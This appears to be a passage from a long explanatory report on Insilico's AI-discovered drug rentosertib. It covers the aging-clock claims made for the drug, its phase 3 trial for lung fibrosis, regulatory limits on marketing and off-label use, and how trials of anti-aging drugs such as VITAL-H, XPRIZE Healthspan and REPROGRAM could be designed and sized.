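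The doctors O'Sullivan quotes were not involved in the study. Dung Trinh, an internist in California, found the consistency across clocks intriguing but said it did not prove that the drug reverses human aging, since some of the changes "may reflect improvement in the underlying disease". He thought the study might show progress in measuring how treatments affect the biology of aging. Zeeshan Khan, who heads geriatric medicine at a New Jersey hospital, cared most about whether patients live "healthier and more functional lives", which clocks don't measure.

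Peter Gliebus, a neurologist in Florida, was impressed that Insilico had used AI both to find the drug's target and to help design the molecule, and that it had reached a candidate so quickly. He added that researchers still have to find out whether such a molecule is safe and works in people. None of the three men specializes in building aging clocks, and they were giving first impressions within a week of publication. A reanalysis of the data Insilico released would be stronger evidence than their comments. The Next Web suggested that the open data might be the most interesting part of the study, and called the biological-age number "a hypothesis with a sample size of 42".

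Some of the trade press was more impressed by how Insilico developed the drug than by the clock readings. Garth, writing for a site that covers the longevity industry, praised the company for building aging biology into every stage, from the choice of target to the design of the trial. Ticong compared the September paper with Insilico's 2024 account of the drug's discovery and found that the earlier account already linked TNIK to aging.

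This shows that Insilico was thinking about aging before the clock results came in, but it doesn't explain how the aging analysis came about. Most of the clocks didn't exist when the trial began in 2023, and the trial's protocol did not allow the follow-up tests on stored blood that the referees wanted. If the trial had been designed around aging from the start, its protocol would have specified the clocks, or at least rules for choosing them, and allowed those tests.

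The sharpest doubts in the general press were about the clocks used to measure biological age. Gizmodo's *Study Suggests AI-Generated Drug Could Slow Aging* points out that researchers still have no universally accepted measure of biological age. It also reports that some doctors warn that aiming treatment at a biological-age score could lead to interventions that harm the body's ability to repair itself.

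Rentosertib illustrates that worry well because it also inhibits a receptor for TGF-β, which helps wounds heal but also drives scarring. The drug could hypothetically slow healing, and the clocks could record that as a benefit.

### Investors and other companies

Vincent reports that Insilico's Hong Kong shares had risen 11% since the announcement by September 9. Two days of trading is too short a period to separate the effect of the clock result from that of other company news or movement in the wider market. Even if the result caused the whole rise, investors need not have believed that rentosertib slows aging. A small chance of selling a drug to most older people is worth a lot compared with sales of a drug for a rare disease. Publicity is also valuable if it makes it easier for a company to raise money or find partners.

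Executives from two other companies spoke about aging in general at the forum in Macau. Kelvin Loh, who runs healthcare at the insurer AIA, said, "We may not cure aging, but we are going to extend life", and worried about who would pay for it. Keith Choy of Haleon, which sells consumer health products, wanted to shorten the decade or so that people typically spend in poor health at the end of life. Neither company develops drugs that compete with rentosertib, so their remarks are weak evidence of what the drug industry thinks of the result.

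### The phase 3 trial

Insilico is now running a phase 3 trial to test whether rentosertib works in IPF. Some reports date the trial's start to July 2026, when the company announced it, and others to September, when the first patient received a dose. In July, American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* still called the trial "upcoming".

In the planned double-blind trial, 320 patients at 47 centers in China will take rentosertib once a day or a placebo for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the annual rate of decline in FVC, according to GeneOnline. Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, who was first author on the phase 2a report, leads the trial.

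Results are probably years away. The phase 2a trial took 14 months to enroll 71 patients at just over 20 sites and treat the last of them for 12 weeks, so each site enrolled about 0.3 patients a month. At that pace, 47 sites would need almost two years to enroll 320 patients, and the last patient would finish treatment in the second half of 2029. Enrollment may be faster because the drug is so well known.

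How small a benefit could the trial detect? Suppose half the patients take the drug and the annual change in FVC has a standard deviation of 300 ml, a figure that planners of earlier IPF trials have used. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

300 × √(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 34 ml a year

The trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 94 ml a year. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once daily had a 119 ml advantage over placebo. If that advantage is real and lasts, the trial should detect it, but effects found in small first trials are often smaller in later ones. The higher dose of nerandomilast, the newest approved IPF drug, reduced patients' loss by about 69 ml over a year in its main trial. If rentosertib did as well, this trial would have only a slightly better than even chance of showing it.

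Some competitors are running much larger trials. In July 2026, Celea Therapeutics gave the first dose in a global trial of about 1,100 adults, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Celea Therapeutics Doses First Patient in Global Phase 3 SURPASS-IPF Trial* (2026). The trial compares Celea's drug, deupirfenidone, with pirfenidone, the drug it was modified from. By the same calculation, a trial of that size could detect a difference of about 51 ml a year. Celea needs more patients than Insilico because its drug has to beat one that already works rather than a placebo.

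Success on the chosen endpoint would not by itself show that the drug slows the disease, because a one-time gain in lung function can look like a slower decline. Suppose the drug gives everyone who takes it a single gain of 100 ml, and doctors measure FVC at the start and every 13 weeks for a year. The drug group is then 100 ml ahead at all four later visits. A straight line fitted through the five points would make the decline look 80 ml a year slower, even though the drug had not slowed it. Patients would still benefit from the extra 100 ml, but to learn whether the drug slows the disease, researchers would have to compare the groups' decline between week 13 and week 52.

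All patients on the drug in phase 3 will take it once a day. The trial therefore can't confirm the most consistent of the September results, because the aging clocks agreed most often for patients on 30 mg twice daily. It could still test the falls in biological age of about three years seen on 60 mg once daily, if Insilico collects the blood samples.

It is unclear whether Insilico will measure biological age in the larger trial. Respiratory Therapy and others summarize published outlines of the trial, which concern lung function and safety. If Insilico does take the measurements, having 160 patients in each group would reduce the standard error of a difference from 1.3 years to about 0.3, again assuming that changes in the readings have a standard deviation of three years. Insilico would also learn whether the readings stay down for a year. It could not tell whether they fell because of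 slower aging or healthier lungs, since every patient again has IPF.

A Chinese trial may also not be enough for approval in the United States. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly whose main trial was run only in China, and asked for a trial in several regions. The FDA may be more flexible about a rare disease with few treatments, but Insilico will probably need more American patients. Its parallel US phase 2a trial, which was still enrolling in 2025, had room for only 60.

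### Insilico's plans for aging

Insilico has long planned to pay for aging research with drugs for diseases. In an interview published as Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), Zhavoronkov said Insilico would wait a few years before starting a full program in brain diseases because it first had to become profitable enough to "eventually invest more resources in aging research". By the same reasoning, the phase 3 trial matters for the company's longevity plans even if it collects no data on aging, because an approved drug would bring in the money for a trial that does.

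His ten-year estimate follows from this order of events. If phase 3 ends in 2029 and approval takes another year, Insilico could begin a long prevention trial in about 2030. A six-year trial, the length planned for TAME, would then end no earlier than about 2036. A company that wanted an earlier answer would have to start studying people without IPF before it had income from the drug.

Healthy people took rentosertib in phase 1 trials that Insilico completed in 2022, according to Drug Discovery Trends. Those trials were too short to fill the gap that Levitt and Ticong describe. A new study in healthy volunteers would need weeks or months of treatment and correspondingly more safety monitoring.

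### What approval for IPF would allow

Approval for IPF would allow Insilico to sell rentosertib for that disease and advertise its effects on it. The label would describe the lung-function results. Insilico could not market the drug as a treatment for aging, and a second trial in another disease would only add that disease to the label.

TechSpot reports that the company describes rentosertib as investigational and unapproved. In the US, a company may publish and discuss research on an investigational drug, but may not promote it as safe or effective for the use it is studying. The company can therefore publish a scientific paper on aging clocks, and an executive can say it "might" have a chance to stop aging.

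After approval, Insilico could tell doctors a little more about uses that aren't on the label. FDA guidance from January 2025 describes how companies can share scientific information about such uses if the studies are sound, relevant to treating patients and presented with their limitations. An exploratory analysis of 42 patients, with no outcome that patients would notice, would probably not meet that standard, but a large trial that measured frailty or new diseases might.

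The FDA's orphan designation, which rentosertib received in February 2023 according to Drug Discovery Trends, does not help with aging either. It is for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the US. If the FDA approves rentosertib for IPF, the designation prevents the agency from approving the same drug from another company for that disease for seven years. Aging affects everyone, so rentosertib would not get this protection as a drug to prevent aging.

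Doctors, however, would have more freedom than the company, because they could prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a use the regulator hasn't approved. Some US longevity clinics already prescribe rapamycin this way. Price would limit demand at first. Nintedanib, which treats the same lung disease as rentosertib, went on sale in the US in 2014 at about $96,000 a year, and insurers would have little reason to pay that much for a healthy person based on an aging-clock reading.

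China, where Insilico is most likely to win its first approval, restricts off-label prescribing more tightly. Since 2022, Chinese law has allowed it only in special circumstances, such as when no effective or better treatment exists, and only with medical evidence for the use and the patient's consent. A clinic could argue that aging has no effective treatment, but it would struggle to produce evidence that rentosertib works against aging.

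Liver damage is the main reason to worry about off-label use. Of the seven phase 2a patients who stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, three were not taking nintedanib, so nintedanib can't explain every case. Doctors who treat IPF already order regular liver tests for patients on the approved drugs, and would catch many problems early. Someone who bought rentosertib through an online clinic might not get those tests. If 1% of 100,000 healthy users developed liver damage serious enough to make them stop, that would be 1,000 cases.

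Phase 3 will give a better estimate of that risk, but mainly for IPF patients over one year. If 160 people take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be nearly 2% (3 ÷ 160, by a standard rule of thumb). A regulator deciding whether to let healthy people take the drug for decades would need longer studies in people without IPF.

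## Trial designs that could show a drug treats aging

Insilico's phase 3 trial will enroll only IPF patients, so it can't show whether rentosertib helps older people without the disease. Insilico has proposed a two-stage way to find out, and other groups are planning or running trials of other drugs in people with no particular disease. ARPA-H is paying for one of the largest, VITAL-H. The XPRIZE Healthspan competition has picked 20 teams to run trials, and researchers in Birmingham, England, have completed a much smaller trial, REPROGRAM.

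| Design | Participants | Length of treatment | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico's blueprint, first stage | Patients in an ordinary disease trial | Set by the disease trial | Aging clocks, as exploratory biomarkers |
| VITAL-H | 726 generally healthy adults aged 60 and over | Three years | Intrinsic capacity |
| XPRIZE Healthspan | Adults aged 50 to 90 | Up to one year | Muscle, cognitive and immune function |
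| REPROGRAM | 60 healthy adults aged 70 and over | Three weeks | Senescent cells in fat |

The designs differ most in what they measure, which largely determines how many people a trial needs, how long it takes and how much a good result would prove.

### Eighty-eight people or 630 events

Suppose a company wants to know whether its drug lowers an aging-clock reading by three years more than a placebo does, and that changes in the reading have a standard deviation of five years. For the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of a false positive as in the TAME calculation, the size of each group is:

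people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Each group would need 2 × 7.84 × (5 ÷ 3)², or about 44 people, for a total of 88. These inputs are illustrative. If changes in the reading had a standard deviation of three years instead of five, 16 people per group would be enough. If the standard deviation stayed at five years but the drug lowered the reading by one year instead of three, each group would need 392.

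Trials of about this size already exist. A trial of tirzepatide, a weight-loss drug, has a planned enrollment of 90 people in two groups, with 24 weeks of treatment and 12 weeks of follow-up, according to registry data that Veeva republishes.

To show that its drug cuts the rate of deaths or diseases by a fifth, the company would need to record about 630 events, however many people take part. This figure comes from the formula that gives TAME's size. The number of people needed depends on how often the events happen. The rates below are illustrative, and the calculation ignores dropouts.

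| What the trial counts | Rate per year | Person-years needed | People needed for three years | People needed for six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among healthy people in their 60s | 1% | 63,000 | 21,000 | 10,500 |
| Death, dementia or lasting disability among healthy people over 70 | 2.1% | 30,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths or major new diseases among people in their 70s at higher risk | 3.5% | 18,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
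| Deaths among people aged about 80 | 5% | 12,600 | 4,200 | 2,100 |

The rate in the second row is close to the rate in ASPREE, a trial of daily aspirin in 19,114 healthy older people, most of them Australians. The trial lasted nearly five years, and aspirin did not help. Trials this large are therefore possible, although aspirin is one of the cheapest drugs in the world.

The clock trial is far cheaper, but it provides much weaker evidence. If 88 people took part for a year and 3.5% of them died or fell ill, there would be only about three deaths or illnesses to compare. That is too few to distinguish a drug that prevented half of all disease from one that caused harm. The company would have to rely on cohort studies to argue that lowering the clock reading was beneficial.

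That argument can be tested, but only in a large trial. On the mortality clock that Kuo and colleagues built, each additional year is associated with a death rate about 10% higher. If lowering a person's reading by three years reduced their risk as much as having a reading three years lower to begin with, the drug should cut deaths by about 25% (1 ÷ 1.1³ ≈ 0.75). A trial to check this would need about 384 deaths, which would mean following 12,800 people in their 60s for three years. That is nearly 150 times as many people as it would take to detect the fall in the reading.

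### Measuring how well people function

Much of the field is looking for something between these two extremes. John Beard, the Columbia researcher who argued for intrinsic capacity at the May 2026 meeting on drugs for aging, thinks disease, disability and death are poor endpoints because the best chance to intervene has passed by the time they occur. He would like doctors to plot adults on health curves, as they plot children on growth charts. In several large population studies, intrinsic capacity fell with age. It also predicted death and dependence on care, even after researchers accounted for age, income and existing diseases.

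This is the same kind of evidence that supports aging clocks, but better function itself benefits patients. Experts convened by ARPA-H proposed a minimum set of tests, which the Reagan-Udall Foundation lists in its meeting summary.

| Part of intrinsic capacity | Proposed tests |
|---|---|
| Movement | Walking speed, and a short test of balance, walking and rising from a chair |
| Cognition | A brief test of memory and thinking, plus one of mental speed or planning |
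| Mood | Questionnaires on depression and on anxiety or distress |
| Senses | Eyesight and hearing |
| Vitality | Not settled; candidates include grip strength, breathing, appetite and energy |

Breathing is hard to use as a measure of aging in a lung drug trial, because a treatment that only repaired the lungs would raise an IPF patient's vitality score and probably their walking speed too. Adding these tests to rentosertib's phase 3 trial would provide more information about how patients feel, but it would not show whether the drug slowed aging or only treated the lung disease.

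Combining the tests into one score helps detect a drug that acts on aging as a whole, but would probably miss a drug with a single strong benefit. Suppose scores on the five tests correlate with each other at 0.3. If a drug improves all of them by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial that uses the average needs about 173 people per group, while a trial that uses any single test needs 392. But if the drug improves one test by 0.5 standard deviations and leaves the others alone, a trial that uses that test needs only 63 people per group, while a trial that uses the average needs 690.

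It is an open question whether a drug can act on "aging as a whole." Steven Kozlowski of the FDA asked at the meeting whether aging has a counterpart to the *g* factor in intelligence research, a general ability that would explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A combined score would be a sensible way to measure such a factor, but if the parts mostly decline for separate reasons, their average doesn't correspond to anything in the body.

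Stephen Kritchevsky of Wake Forest University prefers a deficit index. Researchers list age-related problems, such as diseases, symptoms and difficulty with daily tasks, and calculate the share each person has. Someone with 8 of 40 problems scores 0.20. Kritchevsky likes the index because it responds to whichever age-related problem a person develops. He pointed to Look AHEAD, a trial of diet and exercise in people with type 2 diabetes, where the program changed the index over its first eight years and the difference lasted another eight.

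Look AHEAD also shows why a company should not promise fewer heart attacks based on an index alone. The trial mainly aimed to prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among 5,145 people, and it ended early because the program was not preventing them. The participants may well have been better off anyway, since the index includes problems that matter in daily life.

David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine distrusts composite endpoints because they are often poorly defined, and researchers who can keep recombining the parts can usually find a version that makes a drug look good. Allison considers lifespan the most credible endpoint. To make it more practical to study, Allison's team counted how many rodents in a very large group died within a fixed period, instead of waiting for most of them to die. The results matched those of full lifespan studies well, and Allison thinks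 the method could also work in a large enough human trial.

Judging by the table of events, a trial with mortality as its endpoint may be practical. In people aged about 80, it would need 4,200 participants for three years, which is well within what ASPREE achieved. However, it would provide little evidence on whether to start the drug at 60, and it could miss a benefit that takes ten years to appear. Alexander Fleming, a former FDA official, doubted that mortality would be a practical endpoint any time soon, but Sandra Kweder, also formerly of the FDA, was not sure that was right.

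In XPRIZE's preliminary survey, many respondents opposed using mortality as a primary endpoint and using an epigenetic clock as the only biomarker. Many favored measuring physical function, cognition and immune aging, and combining them through intrinsic capacity or something like it. Jamie Justice, who runs the Healthspan competition, said the results were not yet a consensus, and a formal survey with more experts was due to follow. The competition uses the same measures, so it isn't surprising that people who had joined it favored them.

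David Glass of the drug company Regeneron called the six-minute walk, a simple test of function, noisy and too dependent on motivation, and asked whether preserving muscle might count as a benefit by itself. But MK-0773 added lean mass without making women stronger or faster, which is a good reason to keep testing physical function.

### VITAL-H and the search for a three-year answer

ARPA-H is putting up to $144 million into PROSPR, its program on healthy aging. That is about twice the highest estimate of what TAME would cost, and most of the work is meant to shorten later trials. In *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026), program manager Andrew Brack said the aim was to "build the train tracks" for large trials. According to ARPA-H's *PROSPR*, the program will develop trial protocols that assess age-related health in three years instead of decades.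 Granted AI, a grant-writing company, describes the target as surrogates that show results "within one to three years".

Seven teams share the money, four from universities and three from biotech companies. Two are mainly looking for better measurements. A team from Stanford, the Buck Institute and elsewhere plans to combine health records, readings from wrist monitors and other data into an intrinsic-capacity score that predicts death, disease and hospital stays over the next 20 years.

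Nir Barzilai, who leads the effort to start TAME, is on another team. That team will look for biomarkers that changed with treatment, using stored samples and data from trials of four existing drugs, including metformin and rapamycin, and from a trial of calorie restriction. This is a cheap way to find candidate biomarkers, but neither project can show within three years that improving a score with a drug makes people healthier over the next 20 years.

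VITAL-H is the part of PROSPR that tests drugs already on the market. In February 2026, ARPA-H awarded up to $38 million for it to the Barshop Institute, an aging-research center in San Antonio. The participants are generally healthy adults aged 60 to 65, and the drugs are rapamycin, dapagliflozin and semaglutide, according to UT Health San Antonio's *Barshop Institute to receive up to $38 million from ARPA-H* (2026). Dapagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of diabetes drugs that Barzilai gave the maximum 12 points on a scale of evidence for effects on aging.

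The plan was to assign 726 people to one of the three drugs or a placebo, according to UT Health San Antonio's *UT San Antonio to lead $38 million national trial testing drugs*. Participants would take one pill a day, wear a ring that tracks their activity, heart and sleep, and visit one of several sites in San Antonio for tests of the five parts of intrinsic capacity. The Paisano, a campus newspaper, reports that the trial should last three years, with visits every six months and video appointments in between. The newspaper describes the drugs as working together, but the four-group design tests each one separately.

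By late November 2026, the plan had changed. UT Health San Antonio's recruitment page, *Validation & Intervention Testing for Aging, Longevity and Healthspan (VITAL-H)*, listed only semaglutide and dapagliflozin, and the age range had widened to 60 to 75. Dropping rapamycin would remove the drug with the longest record of extending life in mice, though that drug also suppresses the immune system at higher doses. Semaglutide has some animal evidence too. The NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* (September 2026) described a study in which treatment late in life slowed aging and lengthened the lives of female mice.

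Including older people should make a drug's effect easier to detect. Most healthy 62-year-olds do well on simple tests of walking and memory, so a drug has little room to improve their scores and little decline to prevent. By 75, more people have started to slow down.

If the trial still enrolls 726 people and divides them equally among two drugs and a placebo, each group will have 242. By the same conventions as before, the trial could detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between either drug and placebo. For walking speed, assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 meters a second, that is 0.05 meters a second, roughly the smallest change that researchers consider meaningful to older people. Groups of this size are large enough for a trial of function but much too small for a trial of disease. At the rate of death, dementia and disability in ASPREE, one drug group and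 the placebo group together would have about 30 events in three years, and the drug would have to cut the rate by nearly two-thirds for the trial to give a clear result.

Elena Volpi, who leads VITAL-H, wants the FDA to recognize intrinsic capacity as a "regulatory-grade endpoint". The trial will supply data to support her case, but it tests the drugs and the endpoint at the same time. If scores don't change, the drugs may have failed or the score may be insensitive. If scores rise on semaglutide, the drug may have slowed aging, or weight loss may have made it easier for people to walk and get out of a chair.

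A related problem, raised by the pharmacist Michael Blyumin in *3 FDA-approved drugs tested in new longevity trial* (Pratt, 2026), is that semaglutide and dapagliflozin already improve diabetes, obesity, heart failure and chronic kidney disease, and probably lengthen the lives of people who have these conditions. VITAL-H accepts people with a body mass index of up to 40, which is severe obesity. A benefit concentrated in the heaviest participants would suggest that the drugs were treating obesity rather than aging. The researchers could check for this by analyzing the leaner participants separately.

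At the lower limit, a body mass index of 20, a person 1.70 meters tall weighs 58 kilograms. Losing a tenth of that on semaglutide would leave them underweight, at an age when losing muscle is dangerous. Many participants will also work out which pill they are taking from whether they lose weight, and those who know they are on the drug may try harder in the walking test.

The schedule is tight. Recruitment is due to begin in 2027, treatment lasts three years, and the funding contract runs for five. If the last participant joins at the end of 2027, treatment will finish at the end of 2030, only weeks before the funding is due to end.

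### One-year trials for a prize

XPRIZE Healthspan requires a faster and larger effect. To win, a team must restore muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least 10 years, and ideally 20, with no more than a year of treatment. According to XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*, the 20 finalists announced in August 2026 will run trials between 2026 and 2029. Ten of them received $1 million each, and up to $81 million remains to be awarded in 2030.

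The treatments include drugs, stem cells, gene therapies and personalized combinations of existing medicines. According to an earlier version of the rules in XPRIZE's *Healthy aging made possible*, participants should be generally healthy but starting to decline, for example by walking more slowly or having mild trouble with memory. This avoids enrolling people who are too fit to improve.

The "years" in the target resemble the years on an aging clock. A treatment that makes an average 75-year-old as strong as the average 65-year-old has restored 10 years. The person is actually stronger, which a clock reading alone can't show, but they may still be declining as fast as before.

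Aerobic fitness falls by roughly 10% a decade in later life, and several months of training can raise it by 10 to 15% in older people who were inactive. By this arithmetic, training can restore a decade of fitness in well under a year, but nobody would describe the person as 10 years younger in every other respect.

A team from Mount Sinai plans to combine exercise with rapamycin and the supplement spermidine in a 12-month trial of 200 people, measuring aerobic fitness, mental speed and immune function. If the comparison group doesn't exercise, the trial can't show whether the drug and supplement added anything to the effect of exercise. Giving everyone the exercise program and only half of them the drug and supplement would show this with the same number of people.

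XPRIZE's most lasting contribution may be its shared data. The University of Utah will coordinate the trials' data, and the University of California San Diego will coordinate shared laboratories and the storage of blood and cells. With 20 trials that measure similar outcomes, researchers could compare treatments' effects on aging clocks with their effects on strength and memory. This would provide the first substantial evidence on whether changes in clocks predict changes in function, but not on whether they predict survival.

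### REPROGRAM's three weeks

REPROGRAM is unusual because its registration, ISRCTN's *Assessment of the effect of geroprotectors on how cells work* (2024), lists "Ageing" as the condition studied. A registry entry is not a regulator's decision, and according to the same record, UK regulators have not approved metformin as a geroprotector. Still, the entry shows that researchers can get ethical approval to test drugs on aging without choosing a disease first.

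The Birmingham team planned to give 60 people either metformin or one of two supplements, fisetin or spermidine, for three weeks. The main outcome was the number of senescent cells in small samples of abdominal fat taken before and after treatment. The team also planned to measure methylation age, inflammation, the immune system and how cells use energy. The trial ended in June 2026, and the registry has no results yet.

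There was no placebo or random assignment. Comparing people with their own earlier samples takes about a quarter as many participants as comparing two groups, which makes a trial much cheaper. Detecting the three-year clock difference would take 22 people instead of 88. The Birmingham team calculated that nine people per drug could reveal a five-point change in the percentage of senescent cells, and planned for 20 to allow for dropouts and include equal numbers of men and women.

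The saving means the trial can't show what caused a change. If the second laboratory run stained cells slightly more faintly than the first, the difference would look like a drug effect. The plan also removes people who can't tolerate the starting dose of metformin, which could bias the result much as missing patients could have in rentosertib's clock analysis. The team presents the trial as a pilot to decide whether a randomized trial is worth running, and the design is reasonable for that purpose.

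The team chose three weeks because patients wait about that long between a diagnosis of early cancer and surgery. It did not intend that to be long enough to slow aging, but hopes such drugs might prepare older patients for an operation. That use is modest and testable. A drug that helped people recover from surgery could be approved for that benefit, regardless of its effect on aging.

A trial in Galveston, Texas, will test a GLP-1 drug in adults aged 55 to 70 who qualify for weight-loss treatment, measuring biological age, cognition, strength and mobility. Ahead of any results, Thomas Blackwell, a professor there, said he hopes to show that the drug slows biological aging by 10 to 15%, adding "Wait till we prove" it, according to Good Morning America. Because the team has several markers to choose from, it should name the one that will determine success before the data come in.

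### The blueprint as a screening test

Insilico's design has two stages. In the first, researchers add aging clocks to disease trials that companies run anyway and look for drugs "warranting dedicated geroprotective studies", as Zhavoronkov put it to the referees. The second stage consists of those studies. The first stage adds little cost because the patients, the placebo group and most of the blood samples are already there.

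A first stage like this is a screening test, so its value depends on its false-alarm rate. Suppose companies add clocks to trials of 100 drugs, of which 10 slow aging, and the clocks detect 8 of those. Suppose 40% of the other 90 also lower the readings because they make sick people healthier. Those 36 false alarms would mean that only 8 of the 44 drugs that pass, or 18%, slow aging. If comparing each drug with an existing treatment for the same disease cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, there would be four or five false alarms, and nearly two-thirds of the drugs that pass would slow aging. All these rates are guesses, but they show how much an active comparison would improve the blueprint.

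Even with a good screen, nearly all the evidence that a drug treats aging must come from the second stage. Nicholas Schork of the HonorHealth Research Institute has suggested making that stage more informative by switching each participant between drug and placebo several times and combining the results. This design would suit clock readings that respond within four weeks, as they seemed to with rentosertib, but not slow changes such as muscle loss. It would also fail if the drug's effects continued after each treatment period.

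### A trial for rentosertib

Rentosertib is the obvious drug to take into a second stage, and most of that stage's design can come from existing trial designs. The sample sizes below are illustrative. They are set for 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of five years for changes in clock readings and 20% dropout.

The first part would compare rentosertib with nintedanib in IPF. Researchers would assign 110 newly diagnosed patients to one of the two drugs for 12 weeks, then offer everyone nintedanib so that nobody went without a proven drug for long. They would measure the same blood proteins as in phase 2a, at the start and at weeks 2, 4, 8 and 12. If readings fell about equally on both drugs, treatment of the lungs would be the likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because rentosertib may improve FVC while nintedanib only slows its decline. The margin of error would also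 be about two years either way, so the trial could detect a large difference between the drugs but not rule out a small one.

The second part would enroll 296 people aged 65 to 80 who don't have IPF but have begun to slow down. A chest scan would exclude anyone with early scarring, which often causes no symptoms. Researchers would assign 74 people each to placebo, 30 mg once daily, 30 mg twice daily and 60 mg once daily. A two-group trial would need only 55 per group, but comparing three regimens with placebo raises the risk of a false positive. Treatment would last 26 weeks, with another 12 weeks of sampling after people stopped, as in the tirzepatide trial.

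Before anyone saw the data, the researchers would publish which clock result was the primary outcome. A reasonable choice is the average of ProtAge and PAC at week 26, since ProtAge predicts age, PAC predicts death, and neither came from Insilico. The secondary outcomes would be a methylation clock, Insilico's own clock, and a version of ProtAge without the proteins that IPF disturbs. Participants would also take the tests of movement, cognition, mood and senses that ARPA-H's experts recommended. The consent form would allow later tests on stored blood, and researchers would keep collecting samples from people who stopped taking the drug.

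It would be worth taking fat samples from a smaller group of volunteers, as in REPROGRAM. Rentosertib reduced staining for senescence in cells grown in dishes, and using the same stain on the fat could show whether this also happens in people, in a tissue that IPF doesn't scar. Each sample leaves a cut about two centimeters long. Rentosertib might slow wound repair because it partly blocks TGF-β, and photographing the cut as it heals would be a simple way to check.

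Liver safety would have to come first. The researchers would test everyone's liver every two weeks at the start and agree in advance when to stop. If none of the 222 people on rentosertib had a serious liver injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%. That result would be enough to decide whether to run a longer trial, but not to recommend the drug to healthy people.

The third part would test one regimen against placebo for two years, with walking speed as the primary endpoint. It would need about 630 participants to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

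| Result | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Readings fall in IPF on both drugs, but not in people without IPF | The clocks detected a treated lung disease | Develop rentosertib for IPF only |
| Readings fall in people without IPF, then return to normal during treatment | A temporary effect on blood proteins | Find out which proteins changed before treating more people |
| Readings stay down in people without IPF, but function doesn't improve | A lasting effect on the clocks with no known benefit | Don't use the clocks to choose a dose |
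| Function improves, but readings don't change | A benefit that the clocks miss | Seek approval for the function that improved |
| Readings stay down and function improves | A possible effect on aging | Run an outcome trial |

Of these designs, only an outcome trial could show whether people on rentosertib stay free of disease or live longer. It would look much like TAME, with about 3,000 people taking the drug or a placebo for six years.
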